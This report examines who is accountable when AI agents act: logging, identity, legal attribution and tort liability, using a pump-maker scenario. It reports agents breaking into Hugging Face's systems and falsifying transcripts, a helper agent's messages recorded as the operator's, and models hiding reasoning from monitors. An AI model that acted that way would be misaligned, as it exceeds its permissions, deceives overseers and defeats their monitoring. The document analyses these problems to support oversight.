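When an agent runs with its creator's access rights, a log may contain the creator's name even if someone else gave the agent its task. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes giving every agent its own permanent identifier, linked to its model version and configuration, and recording that identifier in every log entry. Authenticated delegation can pass such an identifier to another company.

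Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, go further and tie the agent to both a verified person and its own code:

1. The owner stores biometric data, such as a face scan, with the agent, which then checks that the person operating it is the owner.
2. The owner proves their identity through an approved institution and registers the agent on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that is very hard to alter. The agent's identifier is a code computed from its program.
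3. When the agent deals with another company, it presents a mathematical proof that the program now running matches the registered one, without revealing the program. It also presents a signed credential that lists its permissions.

In a prototype, the other company could check such a proof in milliseconds. This would make it hard to run a different program under a registered agent's name. It would help less with the July order, because an identifier computed only from the program doesn't change when the agent saves a note. The underlying model can also change, and Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that vendors disclose little about how often they update their models. Each log entry should therefore include a hash of the agent's memory and the most precise model version the vendor will disclose.

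An identifier shows whose agent acted, but the registered owner isn't always the right person to answer for the act. If the buyer had registered the purchasing agent, every order would carry the buyer's name, even orders that resulted from rules set by the head of purchasing.

### Logs and decision journals

An append-only log accepts additions but no edits. A common way to protect one is to include in each entry a hash of the previous entry, so that if someone changes an entry, it no longer matches the hash in the next. A company that runs its own log could still alter an entry and recalculate the later hashes, but this would be much harder to hide if its auditor received the latest hash every week.

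It also matters who writes the entries. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) warns that agents often record their own approvals and that some of their acts may leave no trace outside their own logs. It recommends testing an agent's log against a record the agent doesn't write. If the pump maker's log contains 212 orders for July and its bank made 214 payments to suppliers, the auditor knows to look for two more orders. A claim such as "a person approved every large order" must also specify the policy version, the period, the records that would settle it and who writes each one.

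Cheng and colleagues propose a framework with a decision journal, which groups records by decision instead of just listing events as a log does. For each decision, the journal holds the context, the agent's reasoning, the policy conditions, the sources of its information and the resulting action, along with any human approval or override. In their sample log from an email agent, a language model assesses a draft as ready for approval, and the log records its reason. The person who started the task receives the approval request and asks for a different event date. The sample is an illustration rather than a test, but it shows a human correction that a log of finished emails would miss.

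*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work of keeping records that trace an agent's acts to a person. Developers build the logging, including which plans the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced the agent. Deployers adapt the logging to their own use and protect it from tampering. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep their records consistent.

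### Springdrift's 23 days

Springdrift combines append-only logs with versioned memory, which keeps every earlier state of what the agent stored. By default it saves a version every five minutes, and the operator can compare any two. If the pump maker compared January's version with July's, it would see the three notes at once.

Brady ran one agent on this system on 19 days of a 23-day period. The agent made 3,797 tool calls and left 24,035 log entries. Those entries and its other stored records took up 41.3 megabytes. At that rate, a year of records would take up less than a gigabyte, so storage space is not a good reason for failing to keep them, at least for a single agent.

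Brady used only the logs to reconstruct one cycle of the agent's work from 28 March. The input passed a safety check, and the system classified the question as complex and sent it to Claude Opus 4.6. Over 56 seconds, the system made six model calls and five tool calls, two of which wrote to memory. The auditor lacks this kind of detail for the July order.

The same deployment also showed how records fail. In the reconstructed cycle, the agent was investigating why the system listed some of its earlier cycles as pending, with no text processed, although they had run. Two weeks earlier, it had found that a day of detailed records was missing, though summaries survived. The most serious fault for accountability was that one of the agent's helper agents could send it messages that the system treated as the operator's, so a record of those messages would have attributed them to the operator, who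 had not written them.

The evidence is thin, as Brady acknowledges. It comes from one agent with one operator, and there was no comparison system. Brady chose five episodes from 98 candidate entries as illustrations and did not rigorously check how accurate the agent's diagnoses were. One minute of work is also much easier to reconstruct than a decision that depends on six months of notes, and nobody involved had a reason to dispute the record.

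### Snapshots of several agents

If the pump maker splits its purchasing between agents, an auditor may want to know the state of all of them at one moment. Suppose one agent checks that a part suits the pump and another places the order. The checking agent clears some seals at 10:01, and the ordering agent buys them at 10:02. A monitoring program asks both for their state. It gets the checking agent's answer at 10:00 and, because of a delay, the ordering agent's at 10:03:

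- Checking agent: "check not finished"
- Ordering agent: "order placed"

Each answer was true when the agent gave it, but together they suggest that the ordering agent skipped the check. The snapshot includes the effect of the clearance message but no record that it was sent.

*Complete CALM* (2026) describes a classic algorithm by Chandy and Lamport that records a consistent state without stopping the system. In this example, the checking agent records "not finished" at 10:00 and immediately sends the ordering agent a marker. Messages between them arrive in the order they were sent, so the marker arrives before the clearance. The ordering agent must record its own state, "waiting", as soon as it receives the marker. The algorithm also saves any messages in transit at the time of the snapshot.

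The resulting picture may never have been true at any single instant. In *Stateful Monitoring and Responsible Deployment of AI Agents*, Biswas calls it a state that "might have occurred". It can reliably show that several agents have reached stages they will not leave, such as "delivered", but not what the checking agent was doing when the ordering agent chose Keller, unless someone took a snapshot then. Biswas's alternative is to combine the agents' logs up to a given time, allowing for differences between their clocks. Logs that link each message to its reply are probably more useful for tracing blame than occasional snapshots.

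Shared memory is even harder to trace. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that when several agents write to the same memory at once, they can leave it in a state that none of them intended. One agent might change a note's supplier from Keller to Brandt while another updates Keller's price, leaving Brandt's name beside Keller's price. According to *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026), nobody has yet formally defined consistency for such a memory. A record of which agent wrote each part of the note would at least let the auditor see how the mismatch arose.

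### The sample dropped in week three

The university's laboratory agent provides a harder test. In week six, the group leader notices that sample 31, a promising battery material, disappeared from the experiments in week three. The output log contains one line: "Sample 31 removed, low capacity." Suppose that a fuller record contains the following:

- The group leader's instructions let the agent drop a sample without asking, but only after two poor measurements.
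- The agent's model has not changed since the experiment began.
- The agent read two result files, both poor, and its journal gives "repeated low capacity" as the reason.
- The measuring instrument's own log, which the agent can't edit, contains only one measurement. The other file is a copy that a backup program saved under a new name.
- The agent's current memory includes a warning that the furnace runs too cool, which could explain the poor result. Earlier versions of the memory show that the agent saved this warning in week four.
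- A research assistant received a list of dropped samples that Friday and did not question it.

The agent broke its two-measurement rule, although its own journal suggests that it followed the rule. It did not ignore the furnace warning, though someone reading only its current memory might think it had. The group leader can now ask who set up the backup program and whether the assistant's list gave enough information to spot the problem. The group leader also has to explain why the agent could drop samples without a second opinion. Because the agent had to keep half the powder in reserve, the laboratory can test sample 31 again.

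The record doesn't prove that the copied file caused the decision, because the agent might have dropped the sample after one poor result anyway.

### Running a decision again

The laboratory could rerun the decision without the copied file, but a language model's output is usually partly random, so the same input can produce different decisions. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a method that stores every answer the agent received from its model and tools, so that investigators can replay the original run with those answers. The replay shows what happened, but a rerun without the file needs new answers from the model.

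Running the agent many times with and without the copied file can provide useful evidence. If the agent dropped the sample in 18 of 20 runs with the file and in 3 of 20 without it, the file very probably mattered. Nobody could say for certain how the original run would have gone without the file.

Such a test requires access to the same model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. A customer can ask its vendor to keep old versions available for a fixed period, or use a model whose weights it can store itself.

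### Stated reasons and real causes

The laboratory agent recorded a reason for dropping sample 31 in its journal, but an agent's account of its reasoning may be incomplete or wrong. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research in which monitoring could fail when the reasoning was the main clue that something had gone wrong.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found in December that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about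 six minutes. Recent models were also better at following instructions to leave specified content out of their written reasoning, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The report has no data on how often models do this in ordinary use.

If this ability carries over from maths to purchasing, an agent could choose between two seals without writing any reasoning. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that gains in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI.

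One reply is that flawed evidence can still be useful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommended monitoring models' written reasoning alongside other safety methods. It also warned that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may not remain possible. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, lists other sources of evidence, including a model's behaviour, memory and internal activity. Henry wants investigators to read the internal activity directly but accepts that the tools for this are at an early stage.

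Many questions about accountability also don't depend on the agent's reasons. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* accepts that even complete records can't establish intent. But the pump maker can establish that its agent ordered a different rubber and didn't contact the engineers, whatever the agent wrote about it. That is enough to ask who let it happen, though not to show that the agent deliberately evaded a limit.

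### Who keeps the evidence

The organisation with the most to lose often holds the records. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI decided which dates METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from the report. Some relevant activity was missing from the data, and agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. METR still received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and wrote that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those the report disclosed. The arrangement worked fairly well, but it depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

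The law only partly solves this. LaRoche (2026) writes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents, but do not specify what evidence they must keep. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". This makes a log possible, but the log could still lack the fields an auditor needs.

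Weekly hashes and outside records make a company's own evidence more credible, but neither would recover a saved note that nobody recorded. To have such notes on record, a customer or regulator has to specify the required fields before anything goes wrong.

### Private data in the record

A full record of what an agent saw may include staff emails, customers' addresses or another laboratory's unpublished results. It can also show in detail how quickly each employee approves requests. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends keeping only what an audit needs and giving each group a different view. Auditors would see policy versions, credentials and overrides. Affected people would see only the action that involved them, its claimed basis, who is responsible and what remedy they have. Brandt could then learn, without seeing Keller's prices, that it lost orders because of a late delivery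 in March, and could point out that the delivery was not its own.

Proofs like those in *Binding Agent ID* can also confirm some facts without revealing the data behind them. For other data, the company can store the sensitive text outside the append-only log and put only a hash in the log, so it can later delete the text without breaking the chain. But after that, nobody can reconstruct what the agent read. Deleting such text after six months protects the pump maker's staff and suppliers better than keeping everything for ten years, but a faulty seal may take two years to fail, and by then the text would be gone.

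## When an agent's act counts as the company's act

A complete record can prove that the pump maker's agent sent an order to Keller, but not that the company itself ordered anything. Lawyers call the question of whether an agent's act counts as the company's "attribution". It comes before any dispute about compensation, because a company can't break a contract it never made.

### Why software is not an agent in law

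Companies have always acted through other people, and agency law decides when those people's acts bind them. In this body of law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The US law firm FKKS takes the main rules from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US case law that courts often follow although it is not itself law:

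- Actual authority exists when the principal has let the agent know that it may act, either expressly or by conduct. If the head of purchasing watches a buyer order seals every month and never objects, the buyer probably has implied authority to continue.
- Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the agent may act. A firm that gives someone the title "head of purchasing" can't easily tell Keller afterwards about a secret spending limit.
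- Ratification happens when a principal knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act. The principal then stands where it would have stood if it had authorised the act.

An AI agent can't be an agent in this sense. A comment in the 2006 Restatement says that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions unexpectedly, its user is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty instrument. The position in English law is less clear. In *Spotlight on agentic AI*, the law firm Bristows calls it a key question whether AI agents are "agents" in the legal sense, given that they have no legal personality.

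The distinction between a human agent and a tool matters most when software exceeds its instructions. If a human buyer signs a contract without actual or apparent authority, the company usually isn't bound by it, and the seller can sue the buyer. If the buyer is software treated as a tool, the seller can't sue it, and the company's argument that it had no authority to order is much the same as arguing that a fax machine had no authority to send one.

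FKKS expects US courts to borrow the rules on authority anyway and ask whether the company that deployed the AI authorised what it did. Settings and permission toggles would be evidence of express authority. Repeatedly letting the AI do a kind of task without stepping in would be evidence of implied authority, which could count against a firm whose agent adapts. The pump maker's agent skipped second quotes for months and nobody objected, so a court might infer consent. But silence is good evidence of consent only when the person who stays silent knows what is happening, and nobody at the pump maker knew about the note.

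A user's permission also doesn't bind the company that the agent deals with. In March 2026 a US federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity that logged in to customers' Amazon accounts at their request. The court thought Amazon was likely to show that Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The case has since gone to an appeal court. FKKS points out that if this reasoning stands, a platform could block any outside agent from its users' accounts.

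### Contracts that nobody reads

The rules on automated contracts focus on the transaction rather than the agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which almost every US state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without a person's review. An electronic agent is a tool, not an agent in the Restatement's sense.

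Under section 14 of the Act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or looked at the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one, as when a shopper clicks a button knowing it will complete the purchase. Ordinary contract law determines the terms. The pump maker therefore can't escape an order just by showing that no employee saw it.

The Act's drafters had preset programs in mind, but in their official comment they anticipated software that learns from experience and changes its own instructions. They left courts free to read the definition of an electronic agent to cover such software. Section 14 does not specify what should happen when the software does something its user would never have agreed to.

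The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed that problem in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. Under the model law, a contract isn't invalid merely because an automated system made it without human review. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act the system's action is, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action counts as the act of the person who uses the system for that purpose.

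The Model Law then makes an exception for unexpected actions. The other party can't rely on the action if, in all the circumstances, two things are true:

1. The party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

A seller who has no reason to suspect a mistake can hold the buyer to the order, even if the order surprised the buyer and the agent reached it in a strange way. That seems a sensible way to divide the risk, since the buyer chose the agent. But a model law binds nobody until a country enacts it.

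### Whose knowledge counts

Both the Model Law and the ordinary law of mistake depend on what someone knew. When computers make the contract, it is not obvious whose knowledge counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine v. B2C2* in 2020.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that quoted prices based on other orders on the exchange. In case there were too few orders, B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, deliberately far from any likely market price. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off its supply of outside prices, and the order book thinned out. Quoine's system then wrongly flagged some customers as having too little collateral and bought ether for them at whatever price was on offer. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine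 reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the customers on the other side of the trades had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 must have known. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the court looked at what Boonen knew. Because the programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, the majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that the fallback price would only ever attract a mistaken buyer, and whether he meant to profit from that. They considered the period from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They found that he had no such knowledge and had set the price as protection. They also thought the customers had misjudged how the exchange would work, not what the contract said. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

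One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have seen immediately that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's approach works for a program that does only what its author wrote. The trial judge had expressly left open how the law should treat a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own. A court can learn much less from the programmer's knowledge when the agent adapts. Suppose Keller sells through its own agent, which has saved the note "the pump maker's system over-orders at month end; confirm quickly". The developer knows nothing about pumps, and the employee who set up the agent in January could not have known about a note from June. If the court considers only what these two people knew, it will conclude that Keller did not know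 about the over-ordering.

A court could count what Keller's staff learned after January, because the majority's test runs up to the moment of the contract, but this helps only if someone read the note. A court could also treat the agent's memory as a company file, so that Keller is taken to know its contents even if nobody opened it. This fits written notes reasonably well, but not habits that the agent acquired through retraining, which nobody can read. Mance's test does not require a court to establish what anyone knew or intended, and it is probably the easiest to apply to software that learns. But it can penalise a company for an opportunity that none of its people noticed.

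### An order for ten times too much

In September a buyer asks the pump maker's agent for 100 shaft seals, which cost €8 each. The agent has saved a note that Keller counts seals in packs of ten, which is true of another product but not this one. It miscalculates the quantity and orders 1,000. The price is €8,000 instead of €800, still below the €10,000 limit, so no software stops the order. Keller's system confirms it within a second.

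Normally the pump maker has to pay. The agent was its tool, nobody had to review the order for it to count, and the pump maker has paid for similar orders from the same account for months. Keller never saw the internal instruction to buy 100.

The position changes if Keller knew or should have known. Under US contract law, a party can generally undo a contract that rests on its own mistake about something basic if the effect is serious, the other side had reason to know of the mistake, and the mistaken party had not taken on the risk. The Model Law's two conditions lead to a similar inquiry. Small changes in the facts could change the result:

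| Facts | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The pump maker's past orders ranged from 50 to 2,000 seals | The order binds it, because 1,000 looked normal |
| It ordered about 100 seals every month for two years | It has a good argument that Keller should have asked |
| The order came with a signed token that capped it at 100 | Keller can't claim that it reasonably believed in authority for 1,000 |
| A Keller salesperson spotted the mistake and hurried the shipment | It has its strongest case for undoing the order |
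| Its own staff noticed the surplus and used the seals anyway | It has probably ratified the order |

The second row is the hardest to apply. Under the Model Law, the pump maker must also show that it could not reasonably have expected such an order. Keller could reply that a firm whose software changes its own purchasing habits ought to expect odd orders. If that reply always worked, the exception would protect nobody who used an adaptive agent. It would be fairer to ask what the firm could have expected after sensible checks. A firm that read the agent's notes every month and tested the risky ones could then claim more convincingly that the order surprised it than a firm that never looked.

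Keller's side was also automated, so no person there saw the order. But software can easily compare a quantity with the customer's last 24 orders. As such checks become common, sellers will find it harder to claim that they had no reason to notice a problem.

Ratification is also hard to apply here, because it requires knowledge. Suppose the agent that made the mistake also records the delivery as received and pays the invoice. It would be strange if software could ratify its own mistake while everyone at the firm was unaware of it. But once the storekeeper sees ten times the usual number of boxes, the firm should tell Keller promptly and leave the boxes sealed.

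Two companies can settle much of this in advance by agreeing on a procedure to detect errors. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a company that followed the procedure can avoid an erroneous order if the other company did not follow it and would have caught the error by doing so. The pump maker and Keller could agree that any order above three times the monthly average needs confirmation from a named person. If Keller shipped 1,000 seals without waiting for that confirmation, the pump maker would have a much simpler defence than arguing mistake.

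### A chatbot's promise

A company's software can also mislead a customer without making a contract on the company's behalf. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. The airline's chatbot said that travellers could claim its reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket, even if they had already travelled, but its answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid about C$1,640 for the round trip, then asked for the reduction, and Air Canada refused. The airline later admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and offered a C$200 coupon.

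Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes online. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the website was more reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, about C$812 in all.

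The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. Air Canada had offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked. The case therefore doesn't establish that a company must honour every answer its software generates. An airline that could show careful testing might have a better defence, though it would still have to explain why it left the two answers inconsistent. The decision also doesn't bind other courts.

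FKKS reads the case as a sign that companies can't disclaim responsibility for AI tools they chose to deploy. California has made part of that idea law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability.

### A vendor as the employer's agent

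In *Mobley v. Workday*, the disputed act is the software vendor's, rather than that of the software itself or the company that deployed it. Many employers use Workday's software to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform and got none. He says one rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination in 2023.

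Workday argued that it supplied tools and its customers made the decisions. US discrimination laws cover employers and define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main claims go forward on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday. She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency. It was important that, on Mobley's account, the software recommended some candidates and rejected others rather than just applying the employers' criteria mechanically.

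The possible legal agent here is Workday, a company that can make agreements and pay damages, so the ruling doesn't contradict the Restatement's view that software can't be an agent. But it gives vendors a reason to care about how much their software decides. A spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience carries out the employer's policy, while a tool that learns from past hiring which applicants to reject takes over part of the employer's judgement. This makes it easier to argue that the employer delegated that judgement to the vendor.

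In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over, going back to September 2020. FKKS's 2026 review of the law describes claims that the court has let proceed and reports no judgment that Workday discriminated. Even if Mobley wins against Workday, the employers may also be liable, because a principal can be responsible for what it delegates.

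The pump maker's platform supplier is less like Workday, because it sold the firm a memory feature and a way to place orders, and the firm decided what to buy. The comparison would be closer if the platform supplier also ran the agent, chose the parts and approved new suppliers for a fee.

### What regulators have said

Regulators have mostly told companies that existing law covers agents. According to *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, March 2026 guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer protection law in Britain, a business is responsible for an AI agent's conduct as it is for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The business should train the agent to respect customers' rights, monitor it, and act quickly if it goes wrong.

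The guidance isn't binding, according to the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but the statutes behind it are. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them. Cochrane's *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026) reports that the CMA imposed more than £11.8 million in fines across all kinds of business between April and October 2026. Consumer law doesn't cover the pump maker's dealings with Keller, because it doesn't protect one company that buys from another. It would apply if the pump maker sold garden pumps to households and let an agent handle refunds.

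Attention has since moved to agents that consumers use themselves. On 30 October 2026 the four regulators in the DRCF issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), on how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents. On 16 November they wrote to the Chancellor and other ministers. According to DRCF (2026), the letter sets out what they expect of firms bringing such products to market. In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) quotes one complaint, that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

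Both documents are statements of intent that create no new duties, but they make it harder for a company to say later that it didn't know what the regulators expected. They can also have practical effects before anyone goes to court. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain on 24 November, the CMA (2026) reported that, after discussions, Meta had changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA wants such terms to contain no surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong.

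Two other members of the DRCF have taken similar positions. The Financial Conduct Authority reminded firms in November that their regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). A director at the data protection regulator said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Neely, *AI agents*, 2026). That regulator had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta but found nobody in breach. It also acknowledged that some questions about AI and data protection law needed to go to the government.

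The law is less clear on when a consumer's own agent binds the consumer. If Muse bought ten garden pumps online instead of one, a British customer could usually cancel the order within 14 days, whoever made the mistake. For purchases without that right, the law firm CMS says in *AI shopping agents* that how UK consumer law applies to shopping agents is uncertain and untested. FKKS thinks the answer in the US will depend largely on what the consumer delegated, how the consumer set up the agent, and whether it asked for confirmation.

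Businesses dealing with each other mostly have to settle by contract when an agent's act counts as the company's. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) observes that most technology contracts still contain a promise that a system will behave as specified, and that drafters now have to separate what an agent was told to do from what it "chose" to do. Many large buyers have banned their suppliers from using agents at all. The law firm thinks this is too blunt, because it would rule out an agent that only reorders a supplier's own stock. The pump maker should check its customers' contracts for such a ban, since its purchasing agent might break one every day.

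Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), spoke about agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson thought it was too early for new laws. Ferguson also criticised companies for describing agents as if they were people, which he saw as an attempt to avoid liability. He said that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody would ask what to do about the tool.

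The comparison is easiest to accept when the tool does what someone told it to. It is harder to accept in cases like the order for 1,000 seals, where the tool did something else. Ferguson's conclusion may still be right in those cases, since under the Restatement the user of a faulty instrument faces the same legal consequences whether or not anyone foresaw the fault. But calling the system a tool isn't enough to justify that conclusion, which also needs an argument about who should bear the risk.

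Five days later, news organisations reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. The agency had launched the investigation earlier in the year, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026), so the speech did not prompt it. *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts, which the FTC Act already prohibits, and could lead to civil penalties. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic by 15 October.

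Ferguson's remarks have no legal force, whereas a company must respond to a subpoena, but neither establishes that anyone broke the law. According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules, although experts doubt that existing US law covers agents that go rogue. Hacking laws, for example, generally require intent, which is hard to find when no person meant the agent to break in. For now, American judges will have to settle most of these questions case by case, using rules written for employees and preset programs.

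## Who pays when an agent causes damage

Even if July's seal order counts as the pump maker's own act, the technician burned by the steam still has to show that someone owes compensation. Contract law is little help, because the technician never bought anything from the pump maker. The claim belongs to tort law, which covers harm between people who may have no agreement. It has three main rules.

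| Rule | What the victim must prove | Whom it makes careful |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone failed to take the care they owed the victim, and this caused the harm | Anyone a court might find careless, but only up to the standard the court sets |
| Vicarious liability | An employee did wrong in the course of work and caused the harm | The employer, who pays even after supervising the employee well |
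| Strict product liability | A product was defective, and the defect caused the harm | The product's maker, who pays even after taking every reasonable step |

Negligence is the most flexible of the three, and *Agentic AI Part II*, by the US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (FKKS), suggests that it may become the main one for agents. A court could ask how carefully a company chose its AI vendor and whether the vendor warned customers that the agent might enter other companies' systems on its own.

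Nobody has settled what reasonable care means for AI agents. The position paper *AI Agents & Liability* proposes using technical research on how autonomous, complex and adaptable systems behave. This research would show which harms a developer could have foreseen and what it could reasonably have done about them. Under that approach, developers can now hardly claim that memory drift is unforeseeable.

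Vicarious liability currently fits agents badly because it requires an employee who did wrong, and software isn't an employee. The technician would have to find a human employee at fault, such as an analyst who was supposed to read the agent's notes and didn't.

Under strict product liability, the technician can sue the pump maker without mentioning the agent. A steam pump with a seal that can't withstand steam is defective, whoever or whatever chose the seal.

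### One accident under three rules

Suppose the accident causes losses of €400,000: €200,000 for the technician's injuries, €60,000 for damaged equipment at the plant, and €140,000 for lost production while the plant is shut. The table shows what the pump maker would owe in tort. It excludes any claim the plant's owner may also have under its contract for the pump.

| What the pump maker did | Negligence | Vicarious liability, if the agent counted as an employee | Strict product liability in the EU |
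|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody read the agent's notes for six months | €400,000 | €400,000 | €200,000 |
| Someone read and tested them every month | €0 | €400,000 | €200,000 |

The negligence column assumes that the victims can prove neglect and the court treats the lost production as a consequence of the damaged equipment. The middle column is hypothetical and also assumes that a careful human buyer would have checked the rubber, since an employer pays only for an employee's wrongs. The last column is lower because EU product liability law doesn't cover the plant's business losses.

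The rules also give the firm different reasons to read the notes. Suppose that a monthly review costs €6,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of such an accident from 3% to 1%. It prevents expected losses of

(0.03 − 0.01) × €400,000 = €8,000

so it is worth doing. Under negligence, a firm that skips the review expects to pay 3% of €400,000, or €12,000 a year, and would do better to spend the €6,000. But if victims can prove neglect in only 40% of cases, the expected bill falls to €4,800 and skipping the review becomes cheaper. The EU product rule has a similar weakness when it stands alone. The review then saves the firm only 2% of €200,000, or €4,000.

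Victims can usually combine the two rules. When both apply, a careless firm expects to pay €6,000 a year to technicians under the product rule and €2,400 to plant owners under negligence, or €8,400 in all. A careful firm spends €6,000 on reviews and expects to pay €2,000 to technicians, or €8,000 in all, which is €400 less than the careless firm.

Another limit of negligence is that the careful firm owes nothing for accidents that happen despite its care. These happen in 1% of years, so other people bear €4,000 of expected losses a year. Because the firm doesn't pay those losses, it has no reason to count them when it decides whether to use an agent at all.

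### Whether tort law needs repair or replacement

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, judges liability rules by how much they benefit society and concludes that AI mostly raises the same problems as other products. Many legal scholars instead think that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing tort law. Herbosch does see real differences in two kinds of system: those that are highly complex or opaque, and those whose benefits go largely to people other than those who pay for them. A developer who had to pay for all of the harm but earned only a small part of the benefit might keep a useful system off the market. Herbosch wants courts and legislators to refine the law for these two kinds of system and leave the rest unchanged.

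Two comparisons support this, one of which is with medical malpractice. A patient whose doctor made a mistake might not have recovered even with correct treatment, and courts have long had to decide such cases without knowing for certain whether the mistake caused the harm. A court hearing a case about the July order faces a similar problem, since the agent might have chosen the same seal without its third note.

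US law distinguishes a manufacturing defect, where one item differs from its intended design, from a design defect, where the whole product line is unsafe. The maker is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, but a victim claiming a design defect often has to show that the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design. Herbosch argues that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would spare victims from having to show how a language model could have been designed more safely.

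Herbosch also distinguishes people who choose to rely on an agent from people who have no say, such as a patient who doesn't know that the hospital uses AI. An article in Lawfare applies a similar idea to users, arguing that they should bear more responsibility the better they can understand the risks, which gives developers a reason to explain their products' limits. The pump maker knows about seals and steam, so it could reasonably be asked to pay for most of the damage. The case for this is much weaker if the platform never explained that the agent can write its own procedures.

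Others want stricter rules for developers. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that the law has essential gaps, especially for companies that build models. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that Congress should consider strict liability when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

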